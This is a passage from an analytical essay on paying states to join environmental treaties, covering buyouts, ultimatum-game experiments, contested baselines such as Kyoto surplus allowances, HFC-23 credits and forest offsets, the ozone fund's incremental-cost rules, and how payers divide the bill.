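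The payment could blur who was responsible for the harm. A buyout seems to reverse the polluter pays principle, which appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992. East could later argue that the others had accepted its right to pollute by paying it to stop. Pelc compares buyouts to the amnesties that sometimes end a conflict, which give up some accountability for past crimes in order to prevent new ones. The moral sacrifice is greater when the past harm is worse. A treaty could reduce the problem by stating that the payment settles no claims about past harm. But East may want a release from those claims as a condition of agreeing, and South would then have to decide what its claims are worth.

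Voters seem less troubled by buyouts than philosophers are. Pelc reports surveys in which majorities of Americans supported them, even for coal. Those who objected mostly disliked rewarding bad actors, and gave less thought to the risk that other groups would become obstructive in the hope of being paid. Timing also matters, because an industry under no pressure has little reason to negotiate and one that is about to close anyway does not need to be bought out.

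Pelc's examples also show that a payment can go to the wrong recipient. Germany phased out coal with generous compensation, while American coal regions and firms, which received no such compensation, still resist climate policy. If East's coal companies can block the treaty at home, a transfer to East's treasury may not end their opposition.

### Do people refuse deals they think unfair?

Much of the argument between Bernstein and the realists depends on whether a poor state would reject a beneficial agreement because its terms are insulting. Nobody can test this experimentally on states, but economists have tested a version of it on individuals since the early 1980s. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

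Many people refuse. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that, on average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders refused 16% of the offers. Refusals were more common when the share was small. If South paid 15 towards East's 30, South would keep 5 of the surplus of 45, or 11%, and responders in the laboratory often refuse shares that small.

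People also care about what else the proposer could have offered. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher had proposers choose between two divisions of ten points, one of which was always eight for the proposer and two for the responder. When the alternative was an even split, 44% of responders refused the 8–2 offer, compared with 9% when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all ten. A poor state might likewise accept harsh terms if it believed that the rich state's parliament would pass nothing better. But a government that could easily give more also has good reason to claim that its parliament would refuse.

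Refusing also becomes less attractive as the sums grow. Andersen, Ertaç, Gneezy and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in villages in northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. When the sum was worth many months of work, hardly anyone turned down even a small share. An island state that expects to lose its territory would probably also find it hard to refuse an agreement that gave it only a small share of the gains.

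A second kind of experiment comes closer to a climate negotiation. In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg, Kallis and colleagues (2011) put 240 students in Germany into groups of six. Each player had €40, and the group had ten rounds to collect €120 in a common account. Players could pay in €0, €2 or €4 each round. If the group missed the target, there was a 50% chance that everyone would lose whatever they had left.

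The experimenters created rich and poor players by fixing what each player paid in the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, three players had to pay €4 per round and the other three paid nothing, which left the poor with €28 and the rich with €40. In the equal groups, everyone paid €2 per round and had €34 left. After that, the players chose how much to pay. In some groups they could also announce how much they intended to pay, but these announcements were not binding.

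| Groups that reached the target | Equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| Without announcements | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With announcements | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality made agreement harder because equal contributions left poor players no better off, on average, than gambling on failure. After the third round, each group still needed €84, or €14 from each player. If everyone in an unequal group paid that, a poor player would keep €14 for certain. A poor player who paid nothing and gambled on failure would also keep €14 on average, half of €28. A rich player would keep €26 under equal contributions, compared with an average of €20 from gambling. If the rich paid €20 each and the poor €8, everyone would finish with €20, and the whole gain over gambling would go to the poor. The successful unequal groups tended to move in this direction, with rich players signalling early that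 they would pay more.

This somewhat supports the idea that poor parties want more than restoration. It is weaker evidence that they refuse out of resentment. There were only ten groups of each kind, and some may have failed because the players could not coordinate, which would explain why announcements helped so much. The players also could not pay each other directly, as states can.

Inexperience does not seem to explain why people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes, Fowler and colleagues, 2014) reports how 102 people from policy and business, with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, played the game. They refused low offers more often than students and the general public did, and the more experienced among them demanded more. But they were playing for themselves. A minister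 who rejects a treaty gives up other people's money, has to answer for it at home, and can usually come back with a counter-offer, so refusing a first offer may be ordinary bargaining.

Real negotiations give mixed evidence on whether perceived injustice prevents agreement. Lefkowitz cites CAFTA, a free trade agreement between the United States and several Central American countries. Drawing on the legal scholar Frank Garcia, he claims that its negotiation, content and implementation ignored or worsened unjust treatment by the United States. All of the countries agreed to it anyway, and Costa Rica's voters narrowly approved it in a 2007 referendum. By contrast, Jamieson recalls that the chief negotiator for the G77, a bloc of developing countries, compared the accord proposed at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference to the Holocaust. The conference took note of the accord but did not adopt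 it.

Two cases cannot settle the matter, especially since states at Copenhagen had plenty of selfish reasons to object, but the cases fit the experiments fairly well. A state that badly needs the agreement will probably accept poor terms that a state able to wait might refuse. North could therefore offer the most desperate states very little and still get them to sign, which is the best reason for not leaving their share to bargaining alone.

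## Setting the baseline against which a loss is counted

East's loss of 30 depends on the baseline, which nobody can observe once the agreement takes effect. Somebody has to estimate the baseline or decide what ought to count as one, and East gains from a baseline that makes its loss look larger.

### Four possible baselines

The example has so far used the most natural baseline, which is what would happen without the agreement. If East would have run its old power stations for ten more years, it loses ten years of cheap electricity. If it was about to close them anyway, it loses almost nothing. This baseline best predicts what East will accept, because East compares signing with what it would otherwise do. It also means that a government that had no plans to clean up receives more compensation than one that had already started.

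East could instead ask the others to use its own projected growth as the baseline. A poor country has good reason to want this, because its past emissions are low and don't reflect the factories it expects to build. But the government that makes the projection also receives the payment. Suppose East's true compliance cost is 40 and it persuades the others to accept 50. Its benefit is still 10, so its payment under restoration rises from 30 to 40. East then gains 10, and North and South together gain 35 instead of 45. They would still gain at any claimed cost below 85, so East can exaggerate its cost substantially before the agreement stops being worthwhile for them.

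A baseline can also depend on what East was legally or morally entitled to do. Suppose 25 of East's cost of 40 is for cuts it already owed the others. Only the remaining 15 then counts as a cost, and subtracting East's benefit of 10 leaves 5 for the others to compensate. East would still be 25 worse off than if it stayed out, so it would refuse to join.

The last possible baseline is what East threatens to do. Suppose East announces new coal plants that would lose it 5 a year and do 25 a year of damage to North and South. East loses nothing by dropping the plan. But if the others believe the threat, a failure of the talks would leave them at −25 instead of 0, and the most they would pay for an agreement rises from 75 to 100. On Handfield's reading of Nozick, they would owe East nothing for dropping such a plan. But East will present the plants as part of its growth plan, and outsiders may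 be unable to tell whether that is true.

### When a state already has a duty to stop

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding in the way judgments are, but they carry weight in later cases and negotiations. The Court found that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. It said that a state may commit a wrongful act if it fails to take appropriate action, for example by producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration or paying subsidies. The state must then stop the wrongful act and still perform the duty it broke. It also owes full reparation to injured states that can show a sufficiently direct causal link between the wrongful act and their injury.

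This seems to rule out compensation for giving up unlawful emissions, since a state can hardly claim a loss from stopping something it had no right to do. The law of reparation supports this view. The Court repeated an old rule that reparation should restore the situation that would probably have existed without the wrongful act. A victim's loss is therefore measured against a world in which the other state did its duty, and it would be odd not to use the same baseline for the wrongdoer's loss.

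The opinion does not, however, give a number like the 25 in the example. The Court said that the wrong lies in breaching a duty, not in the emissions themselves, and it declined to assess any particular state. How much a state has to do also depends on its responsibilities and capabilities. In *ICJ Advisory Opinion Fossil Fuel Feuds in The Hague*, van Asselt and Rao conclude that producers now have to show that their activities are lawful, though the Court did not declare all fossil fuel activity illegal. Several major producers had told the Court that they had no specific obligations, while some small island states argued that other states had already breached their obligations. Producers can also invoke sovereignty over their natural resources, a principle that Bouwer, Shapovalova and Fermeglia (2026), in *Towards a Principle-Based Framework for an Equitable Global Fossil Fuel Phase-Out*,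 try to reconcile with the duty to prevent harm. East could accept the whole opinion and still maintain that its coal plants meet the standard.

A duty to cut emissions also does not settle who pays for the cuts, since the Court found that parties to the Paris Agreement must cooperate, including by transferring money and technology. But if other states pay a rich state such as East to stop doing something unlawful, they are paying it to join, and calling the money compensation would be misleading.

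### Kyoto's surplus allowances

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave each industrialised state with a target a fixed number of emission allowances for 2008–2012. Each allowance covered one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and a state could sell any it did not need. The targets used 1990 as the base year. *Surplus decisions explained* (2013), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, points out that emissions in Russia, Ukraine and most of Central and Eastern Europe had already dropped significantly by 1997. The collapse of Soviet industry left these states with allowances they would never use.

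The same group's *Doha on AAUs* puts the surplus at over 13 billion tonnes, most of it in the former Soviet bloc. Point Carbon (2012), a market analysis firm, attributed 5.8 billion of this to Russia and estimated demand at 11.5 million tonnes, less than a thousandth of the total surplus. Critics called the surplus "hot air". A state that bought a surplus allowance could emit an extra tonne even though the seller had done nothing to cut its emissions.

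Governments tried to correct this at Doha in 2012. They limited the use of old allowances and stopped states from building up a new surplus by choosing a weak target. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan objected strongly. The Dutch environmental agency PBL had warned during the earlier Copenhagen negotiations that cancelling Russia's surplus against its will might well lead it to leave the treaty. An inflated baseline can work as a side payment, so correcting it later removes that payment.

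The Paris Agreement lets states choose their own targets, so hot air could return. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets* (2019) estimated that easily beaten targets could create between 18.7 and 28.3 billion tonnes of it.

### Producing a waste gas in order to destroy it

Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries earned credits for cutting emissions below a baseline and sold them to polluters in industrialised countries. About a third of the credits went to factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant. The process also produces HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the factories could burn. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that 19 projects received 540 million credits for burning the gas.

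Burning one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that burning the gas cost less than €1 per credit, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008. The usual baseline was a plant's highest annual refrigerant output in the baseline years multiplied by its lowest waste-gas rate in those years, with the rate capped at 3%.

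Suppose a plant with a 3% baseline makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year. At that rate it produces 300 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns 3.5 million credits. If it ran more cleanly, at 1.1%, it would produce 110 tonnes and earn 2.2 million fewer credits. At €10 each, that would cost it €22 million a year.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) analysed 163 monitoring reports. Most plants ran at or just above the waste rate that earned them the most credits. The report describes one plant whose waste rate fell to 1.1% while it could not earn credits because it had already reached its yearly limit. Another plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) concludes that the crediting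 rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant the plants made.

Something similar happened in Russia under a parallel scheme for industrialised countries. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, describes a plant that had historically produced another waste gas, SF6, at a rate of 2%. That rate rose to 16.9% after the plant began claiming credits.

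Munnings and colleagues doubt that the CDM's HFC-23 projects increased emissions overall. The baselines stayed fixed while refrigerant production in developing countries grew, so the plants probably burned some gas without earning credits for it. In the case they think most realistic, the excess credits and the uncredited cuts roughly cancel out. But the results for that case range from about 118 million tonnes of extra emissions to a cut of 503 million, depending on how fast emissions would have grown anyway. The middle estimate is a weak basis for saying the scheme did no harm, because it uses a growth rate that one expert suggested as reasonable for a single plant.

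Even if the emissions balanced, the payments far exceeded the cost. The equipment cost around $13.6 million to install, and the plant in the example would earn €35 million a year at €10 a credit. The Chinese government taxed the revenue from its plants at 65%. The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010, and a later version capped the waste rate at 1%.

### Forests that might have survived anyway

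Forest credits depend on a baseline, which is a forecast of how much forest people would otherwise clear. If a project's developers forecast a loss of 1,000 hectares a year and only 300 disappear, the project earns credits for saving 700. If only 400 would have disappeared without the project, it has saved 100, and six-sevenths of its credits correspond to no saved forest. Such projects, known as REDD+, supply nearly a quarter of the voluntary market, where companies buy credits by choice, according to *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits* (West, 2025). Governments that pay each other to protect forests also have to choose baselines.

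West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, compared the projects' deforestation forecasts with what happened in similar areas without projects. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that they studied 26 sites in Southeast Asia, Africa and South America, focusing on 18 with enough public information about their baselines. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it much less than they claimed. In an article for the forest research centre CIFOR, members of the team compared the baselines to rubber bands because developers could choose between very different extrapolations from local history. Many projects also protected remote forest that few people were likely to clear.

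The industry replied quickly. Verra, which registers such projects, objected in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), published on its website, that 26 projects was a small sample when it had 93 registered. Everland, a company that markets forest credits, argued in Ecosystem Marketplace's *Science vs West* that the study had overstated the baselines the projects used. Both Verra and Everland have a financial interest in the credits. Everland's objection matters more because, if it is right, the gap between claimed and real savings was smaller than the study found.

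A later study with a larger sample, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries. It compared each project area with a weighted mix of unprotected areas chosen to resemble it, and found statistically significant effects in only a minority of project units. The German research centre iDiv, where one of the team works, says that many of the weaker projects still achieved part of what they had promised. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis, also reports that independent evaluations have found substantial over-issuance. There is now fairly strong evidence that baselines were often too high, but it does not show that the projects were useless.

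### Oil that exporters expected to sell

Oil exporters expect to lose sales when other countries use less oil. Article 4.8 of the UN climate convention requires parties to consider what they can do for developing countries harmed by climate change or by the measures taken against it, including through funding, insurance and technology. Article 4.10 requires them to take account of economies that depend heavily on income from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and other exporters have used these articles to argue for compensation, but neither entitles them to a specific sum.

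The size of a compensation claim would depend heavily on a price forecast. If an exporter sells a billion barrels a year at $70 and says the price would have been $80 without climate policy, its claim is $10 billion a year. If the right forecast was $75, the claim halves, and oil prices can move by $5 in a week. A recession or a new rival producer could also have lowered the price. Lost revenue overstates the loss in any case, because the exporter avoids the cost of extracting the oil it leaves in the ground and may be able to sell that oil later. Bouwer and colleagues add that production does not always benefit the state as much as people assume, especially where multinational companies receive much of the revenue.

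The choice of baseline matters even more for oil that nobody may ever extract. Bouwer and colleagues cite research that 58% of oil must stay in the ground to limit warming to 1.5°C. Exporters could claim for all the sales they lose by leaving it there if the baseline is a world without climate policy, but for none of them if the baseline is a world that meets the Paris goal. However, states have not agreed whose oil must stay in the ground.

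East avoids its loss by staying out, but an exporter loses sales whether or not it joins, because its customers are cutting back. The other states therefore have less reason to pay it to join. They may still have to pay it to cooperate, since UN climate conferences take most decisions by consensus and an exporter can delay them.

### Making baselines harder to inflate

Counting only activity from before the negotiations helps stop participants from inflating the baseline. The organisers of the HFC-23 scheme announced it in 2003 but included 2004 in the baseline years, and some plants seem to have used the time to raise their output or their waste rate. The rules excluded new plants so that nobody could build one just to earn credits, but this left new plants with no reason to burn their gas. An early cut-off date can also become outdated. Russia's surplus came from using 1990 as the base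 year, even though nobody in 1997 could change what Russia had emitted in 1990.

An independent forecaster has less reason to exaggerate than the state that will be paid, but can still be badly wrong. Energy scenarios from around 2000 put Russia's surplus for 2008–2012 between 9 million and 900 million tonnes of carbon. The payers could instead wait and compare the outcome with similar places, as researchers did with forests. The recipient would then bear its costs without knowing how much it would be paid. Finding a comparison is also much harder for a whole country, or for a national AI programme, than for a patch of forest.

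A common baseline removes each party's incentive to inflate its own. Carbon Market Watch proposed crediting every HFC-23 plant as if its waste rate were 0.2%, far below what any of them achieved. A plant would then earn nothing by making more gas, but burning the gas was so cheap that it would still be profitable at a credit price of about $10. Munnings and colleagues caution that other kinds of project might drop out if they had to make large cuts without credit. If states shared a baseline, such as emissions per person, a state far above it might be offered too little to join, while a state already below it would be paid for doing nothing, as happened with Kyoto's surplus.

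Negotiators can also revise the baseline as states grow richer or poorer. In *Rethinking International Distributive Justice* (2013), the legal scholar Ilan Benshalom argues that this can serve a rich state's own interests. A rich state that accepts heavy obligations today risks seeing its rivals catch up while its obligations stay the same. If obligations follow economic ability, it is partly insured against relative decline and can promise more. But revision makes payments harder to plan, and a state that expects a review has a reason to keep its emissions high until the review is over. A treaty can limit this by fixing the formula at the start and basing each revision on several years of data, though the baseline will then respond more slowly to real changes in a state's circumstances.

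## Measuring the loss: what the ozone fund paid for

Once the parties agree on a baseline, they still have to put a price on a state's loss. The fullest record of how to do this comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 1991 its Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries roughly what it costs them to give up these chemicals, and little more.

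### Why China and India waited

The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, rise into the atmosphere and break down the ozone. The 1987 treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had ten more years to comply and could increase their use up to that limit in the meantime.

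China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They had about two billion people between them, so if their use of CFCs had grown to just 0.3 kilograms per person, it would have reached 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world used in 1986 and enough to cancel the cuts that industrialised countries had promised. Both governments expected many more people to buy refrigerators. CFCs were cheap, and foreign companies held patents on many of the substitutes. Industrialised countries had also done nearly all the damage to the ozone layer so far.

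Nobody knew what a phase-out would cost developing countries when a working group met in the months before the London conference of June 1990. Brazil, China, Egypt and India were still preparing their own cost studies, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, and the chairman thought the early results were too preliminary to add much. One delegation wanted to take the money for the phase-out from the World Bank's existing resources, but developing countries might have received those funds anyway.

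The London conference rejected that idea. Under Article 10 of the protocol, as the Ozone Secretariat publishes it, contributions must be additional to other transfers, and the fund "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying, compared with what would have been done otherwise. If a company would have spent $2 million on a production line that uses CFCs and spends $2.6 million on one that doesn't, the incremental cost is $0.6 million. Because the costs had to be "agreed", donors did not have to pay whatever a country claimed.

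The parties budgeted $160 million for the fund's first three years. To bring in China and India, they set aside another $80 million, to be added if the two countries joined. Both did within two years, China in 1991 and India in 1992. The amended treaty acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. The fund's effect is hard to separate from that of the treaty's trade restrictions, which barred members from trading CFCs with outsiders.

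### From country programme to payment

A government that wanted money first drew up a country programme, which recorded how much of each chemical its industries used and how it planned to end that use. It then worked with an implementing agency, either the World Bank or one of three UN bodies, on proposals for particular factories. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Multilateral Fund* place these agencies under the supervision of an executive committee.

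The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* specifies what a proposal can include. A factory owner can claim for patents and designs, new equipment, retraining, and research to adapt a technology to local conditions. If a plant closes early and nothing replaces it, the owner can claim for the lost capacity. The list also covers higher running costs, such as more expensive raw materials, but only for a transition period. Proposals should use the most cost-effective option, avoid double-counting and take savings into account case by case. The fund also tries to exclude improvements that a company would have made anyway, such as buying a larger machine or replacing worn-out equipment.

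The executive committee decides on each proposal. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee for the Interim Multilateral Fund* gave it seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and the two groups are still equal in size. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision requires two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of each group, according to the Ozone Secretariat. If all 14 members voted, a proposal backed by seven donors and three recipients would have two-thirds of the votes but would still fail. Neither group can therefore set the price without support from the other.

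In 1995 the committee also capped how much it would pay per kilogram of yearly use that a project eliminated. The cap was $13.76 for household refrigerators, for example, and $4.40 for spray cans. The following calculation applies the refrigerator cap to a hypothetical factory with invented costs. The factory uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year, some in the cooling circuit and some to make insulating foam.

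| Item | Amount (US$) |
|---|---|
| New equipment | 900,000 |
| Less the part that adds capacity | −150,000 |
| Training and trials | 60,000 |
| Dearer materials during the transition | 80,000 |
| Less savings on a cheaper foaming agent | −40,000 |
| Incremental cost | 850,000 |
| Most the fund would pay (50,000 kg × $13.76) | 688,000 |

The incremental cost is $17 per kilogram, which is above the limit, so the company would have to pay the other $162,000 itself. If investors from an industrialised country owned part of the company, the fund would also exclude their share of the cost.

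The committee often negotiated one price for closing all of a country's CFC plants. In 1999 it agreed to pay India $82 million to end its CFC production by 2010. India was then making about 22,600 tonnes a year, so the price was roughly $3.60 per kilogram of yearly production. The agreement set a lower production ceiling for each year, and the committee paid each yearly instalment after an audit confirmed that India had stayed below the ceiling. India could not ask for more if the closures cost more than expected, so it had a reason to keep costs down.

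The fund deducts the savings in the table, which come from a cheaper chemical, but not the benefits a country gets from a healthier ozone layer, such as fewer skin cancers. In principle, then, developing countries receive their full compliance cost. But the limits and exclusions reduce the payment, and a factory that has to find $162,000 of its own may get less than its loss.

### Why the fund could not simply ask

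Paying each country its own estimate of compliance costs would have encouraged inflated estimates, because a government and its companies know their factories much better than the committee in Montreal does and gain from every dollar they add. Invoices only partly solve this. An auditor can find out what a new foaming machine cost, but can't as easily find out whether the owner would have bought one next year anyway, or whether a cheaper substitute would have worked as well. The implementing agencies have engineers who can judge such things, but the agencies receive a percentage of each project's budget to cover their own costs, so they have little reason to bargain it down.

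Suppose three factories each use 100 tonnes a year, and converting them costs $5, $9 and $16 per kilogram. The fund knows the range of costs but not which factory has which cost. The table compares three ways of paying the factories, in millions of dollars.

| | Factory A | Factory B | Factory C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Fund pays whatever they claim | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
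| Fund repays proven costs, up to $10 per kg | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Fund pays everyone $10 per kg | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If the fund accepts every claim, the other two factories will claim costs as high as C's, and the bill will rise from 3.0 to 4.8. A ceiling of $10 prevents this but leaves C 0.6 short. The ceiling also works only as well as the fund can verify costs. If the fund repays whatever factory A spends up to the ceiling, A has no reason to economise and may buy more expensive equipment than it needs.

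A standard rate removes that temptation, because A keeps whatever it saves. The fund also no longer has to find out what A spends. In this example it pays out the 3.0 that the three conversions cost, yet A makes a profit of 0.5 and C still cannot afford to convert. The fund could raise the rate to $16 to bring C in, but it would then pay 4.8 again. Any payer that cannot see individual costs must either overpay some parties or lose others. An auction could help by making factories underbid each other, but only if enough of them compete. A country with a single producer can hold out for a high price.

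Companies sometimes need less help than they were offered. The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, reports in Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* that companies in a Brazilian refrigeration project are converting whole product lines and starting further conversions at their own expense. UNIDO takes this as a sign that the technology and the market are ready. It might also mean that some would have converted without the grant, although a second conversion is usually cheaper once a company's engineers have done the first.

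### Whom the limits underpay

A limit per kilogram is hardest on small users, because much of the cost of converting a factory doesn't depend on its size. A workshop that needs $200,000 of equipment to eliminate 5 tonnes a year costs $40 per kilogram to convert, while a factory that needs $600,000 to eliminate 100 tonnes a year costs $6. The committee has made exceptions for countries that use very little and set aside money for small firms, but each exception brings back some of the difficulty of judging individual claims.

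Growing countries also have reason to complain. An early paper for the parties' working group, published by the Ozone Secretariat, pointed out that demand in developing countries was rising very fast and that existing factories could not meet it. Without the protocol, these countries would have expanded their factories or built new ones that used the old chemicals. Expanding with substitutes instead would be a heavy burden unless the fund helped. But the committee refused to pay for converting capacity installed after July 1995. Like the similar rule for HFC-23 credits, this stopped anyone from building a plant just to collect the money, but it also gave a country that industrialised in 2000 less help than one that had done so in 1985.

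The ozone fund's list of eligible costs includes retraining but not the wages workers lose when a plant closes.

### What the money achieved

By 2015 the executive committee had approved more than $3.0 billion of projects, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *75th Meeting of The Executive Committee of The Multilateral Fund*. The Ozone Secretariat says the world has now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The fund was responsible for only part of this, since industrialised countries used most of these chemicals and gave them up at their own expense. The fund stopped developing countries from replacing them as the main users.

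The fund's work now includes HFCs, which replaced many of the older chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to cut them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that developing countries' production and use began to fall in 2023. The fund approved first-stage plans for 91 countries totalling $174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million each. Because these early targets are fairly easy, meeting them does not yet show that such small sums are enough.

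Compliance figures also depend heavily on what governments report. The Ozone Secretariat acknowledges that atmospheric observations of HFC-23 do not match reported emissions. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties asked for more analysis but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

At the same meeting, the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029. Only $360 million is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier budgets. The treaty's expert panel, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The Ozone Secretariat describes the support as adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates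 thought it did not fully reflect what countries need.

The new budget is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate and a sharp drop from the $965 million for 2024–2026, which NS Energy's *US, China, and UAE convene summit to accelerate actions to cut methane* calls the largest in the fund's history. The leftover money may mean that countries could not spend the last budget as fast as planned. If so, the panel's estimate may be too high for the next three years. If the estimate is right, the committee will have to delay projects or approve less for each one. A promise to meet all *agreed* costs covers only the amount that donors are willing to agree to.

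### The Global Environment Facility's version

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) applies the same idea to a much wider range of problems, including climate change and the loss of species. It pays the agreed incremental cost of achieving global environmental benefits. The country is expected to pay for whatever it would have done in its own interest, and the GEF covers the added cost of benefiting the rest of the world.

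Suppose a country plans to build a coal power station for $100 million, and a wind farm that supplied the same electricity would cost $130 million over its lifetime. The incremental cost is $30 million. But the wind farm's cleaner air might also save the country $12 million in health care. Under the restoration rule, this saving is subtracted and the country would receive $18 million. Economists have argued over whether the GEF should subtract such local benefits. If it does, a country that cares more about its own air receives less.

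The baseline is also harder to establish for conservation projects than for a factory that uses CFCs. Protecting a wetland has no equivalent of the price per kilogram, and someone has to guess what would have happened to the wetland otherwise. When negotiators were preparing to implement the UN biodiversity convention, a working group had to ask its secretariat to find out what "full incremental costs" meant. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that the group also wanted an indicative list of such costs, drawn up with help from the ozone fund and the GEF. In 2006 the GEF's evaluation office found that the calculations confused many project staff and added nothing useful to the design of projects. The GEF then replaced them with a simpler explanation of what its money would change.

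The Global Environment Facility has provided more than $27 billion over three decades and mobilised another $155 billion from others, according to a press release it issued in 2026. Those totals do not show how much of the $155 billion governments and companies would have spent anyway, and an incremental-cost rule cannot be applied without that information.

### What made ozone easier

Only a small number of companies made CFCs, which gave the ozone fund an advantage that other agreements may lack. India, for example, had just four producers. A committee could negotiate with these companies and send auditors to their plants to count what they made. Paying every farmer who clears forest or every household that burns coal would have been much harder.

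Substitutes also existed or were close to market when the fund began, so suppliers could quote prices for them. Some substitutes saved money. Factories that moved from CFCs to HFCs are having to change again, but they can keep making refrigerators throughout. An oil exporter that leaves its oil in the ground has no equivalent product to sell, and a state that gives up frontier AI may not find a safer system that can do the same things. Their losses would be mainly future income or power, which nobody can price from suppliers' quotes for equipment.

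The sums were also small. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) puts the fund's earlier budgets at about $500 million for each three-year period, or less than $170 million a year for the entire developing world. The oil exporter in the earlier example could claim $5 billion a year even on the lower price forecast, about 30 times as much. Donors might tolerate some exaggerated claims when the total is $170 million a year, but a 20% error in the exporter's claim would cost them $1 billion a year.

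Finally, the treaty's trade restrictions made staying out less attractive. A country outside it could expect to lose its foreign suppliers of CFCs and some of its export markets, so a payment somewhat below its costs could still be enough to make it join. The same payment may not be enough if outsiders can trade as before.

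## Deciding who pays, and how large the bill becomes

In most of the examples so far, North has paid East's 30 on its own. South gains from the agreement too, so North could reasonably ask it to contribute. They could divide the bill in proportion to what each gains. North gains 55 and South 20, so North would pay 22 and South 8, and each would keep 60% of its gain. If they divided it by ability to pay instead, North, the richer of the two, would pay all 30.

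### Paying by gain or by income

As long as the agreement has a surplus, dividing the bill in proportion to gains never costs a payer more than it gains. Dividing it by ability to pay can leave a payer worse off. If East needed 60 instead of 30 and North paid alone, North would end at −5 and so would refuse, even though the two winners together gain 75, enough to cover the bill.

But South is poorer than East, so dividing the bill according to gain sends 8 from a poor state to a richer one. It also makes South pay more the more it suffers from the pollution, because if South floods every year, it benefits more from the agreement. South would have a reason to understate its gain, much as East has a reason to exaggerate its loss, whereas national income is harder to misstate.

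Governments already use income to divide other bills. Kingston points out that contributions to the UN's general budget follow national income, except that the least developed countries pay at most 0.01% each and no country pays more than 22%. In practice, the 22% ceiling helps only the United States. If North's income were $9 trillion and South's $1 trillion, North would pay 27 and South 3 under the same rule without the ceilings.

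Fabre (2026), in *Beyond Current Initiatives*, suggests a rule for climate transfers in which each country contributes in proportion to its national income and receives in proportion to its population, so countries with above-average income per head pay on balance. The rule is simple and fairly generous to poor countries, but it ignores compliance costs. East is rich, so it would probably have to pay instead of receiving 30, and would stay out of the agreement.

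A country's share of the bill can depend on its past emissions as well as its income. In *A New Idea as COP30 Approaches*, Hahnel uses an online calculator from the Climate Equity Reference Project, which works out each country's fair share from both and leaves out the emissions of people below a minimal standard of living. He gives the two factors equal weight and counts emissions since 1990. On these settings, the latest American pledge fell short of a fair share by 16.1 tonnes per person, while Kenya's exceeded its fair share by 0.5 tonnes. Hahnel notes that many rich countries have pledged about as much as they could reasonably cut at home, but have not pledged to pay for further cuts elsewhere. He cites an estimate that the United States could do its whole share, at home and abroad, for roughly 1.5% of GDP.

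Hahnel thinks the choice of weights rarely makes much difference, but Kingston, who looked at several such calculators, thinks the choice of measure matters a lot. Governments would probably fight over these choices even if they changed each country's share only slightly, because one percentage point of a trillion-dollar bill is $10 billion.

### A bill for 69 countries

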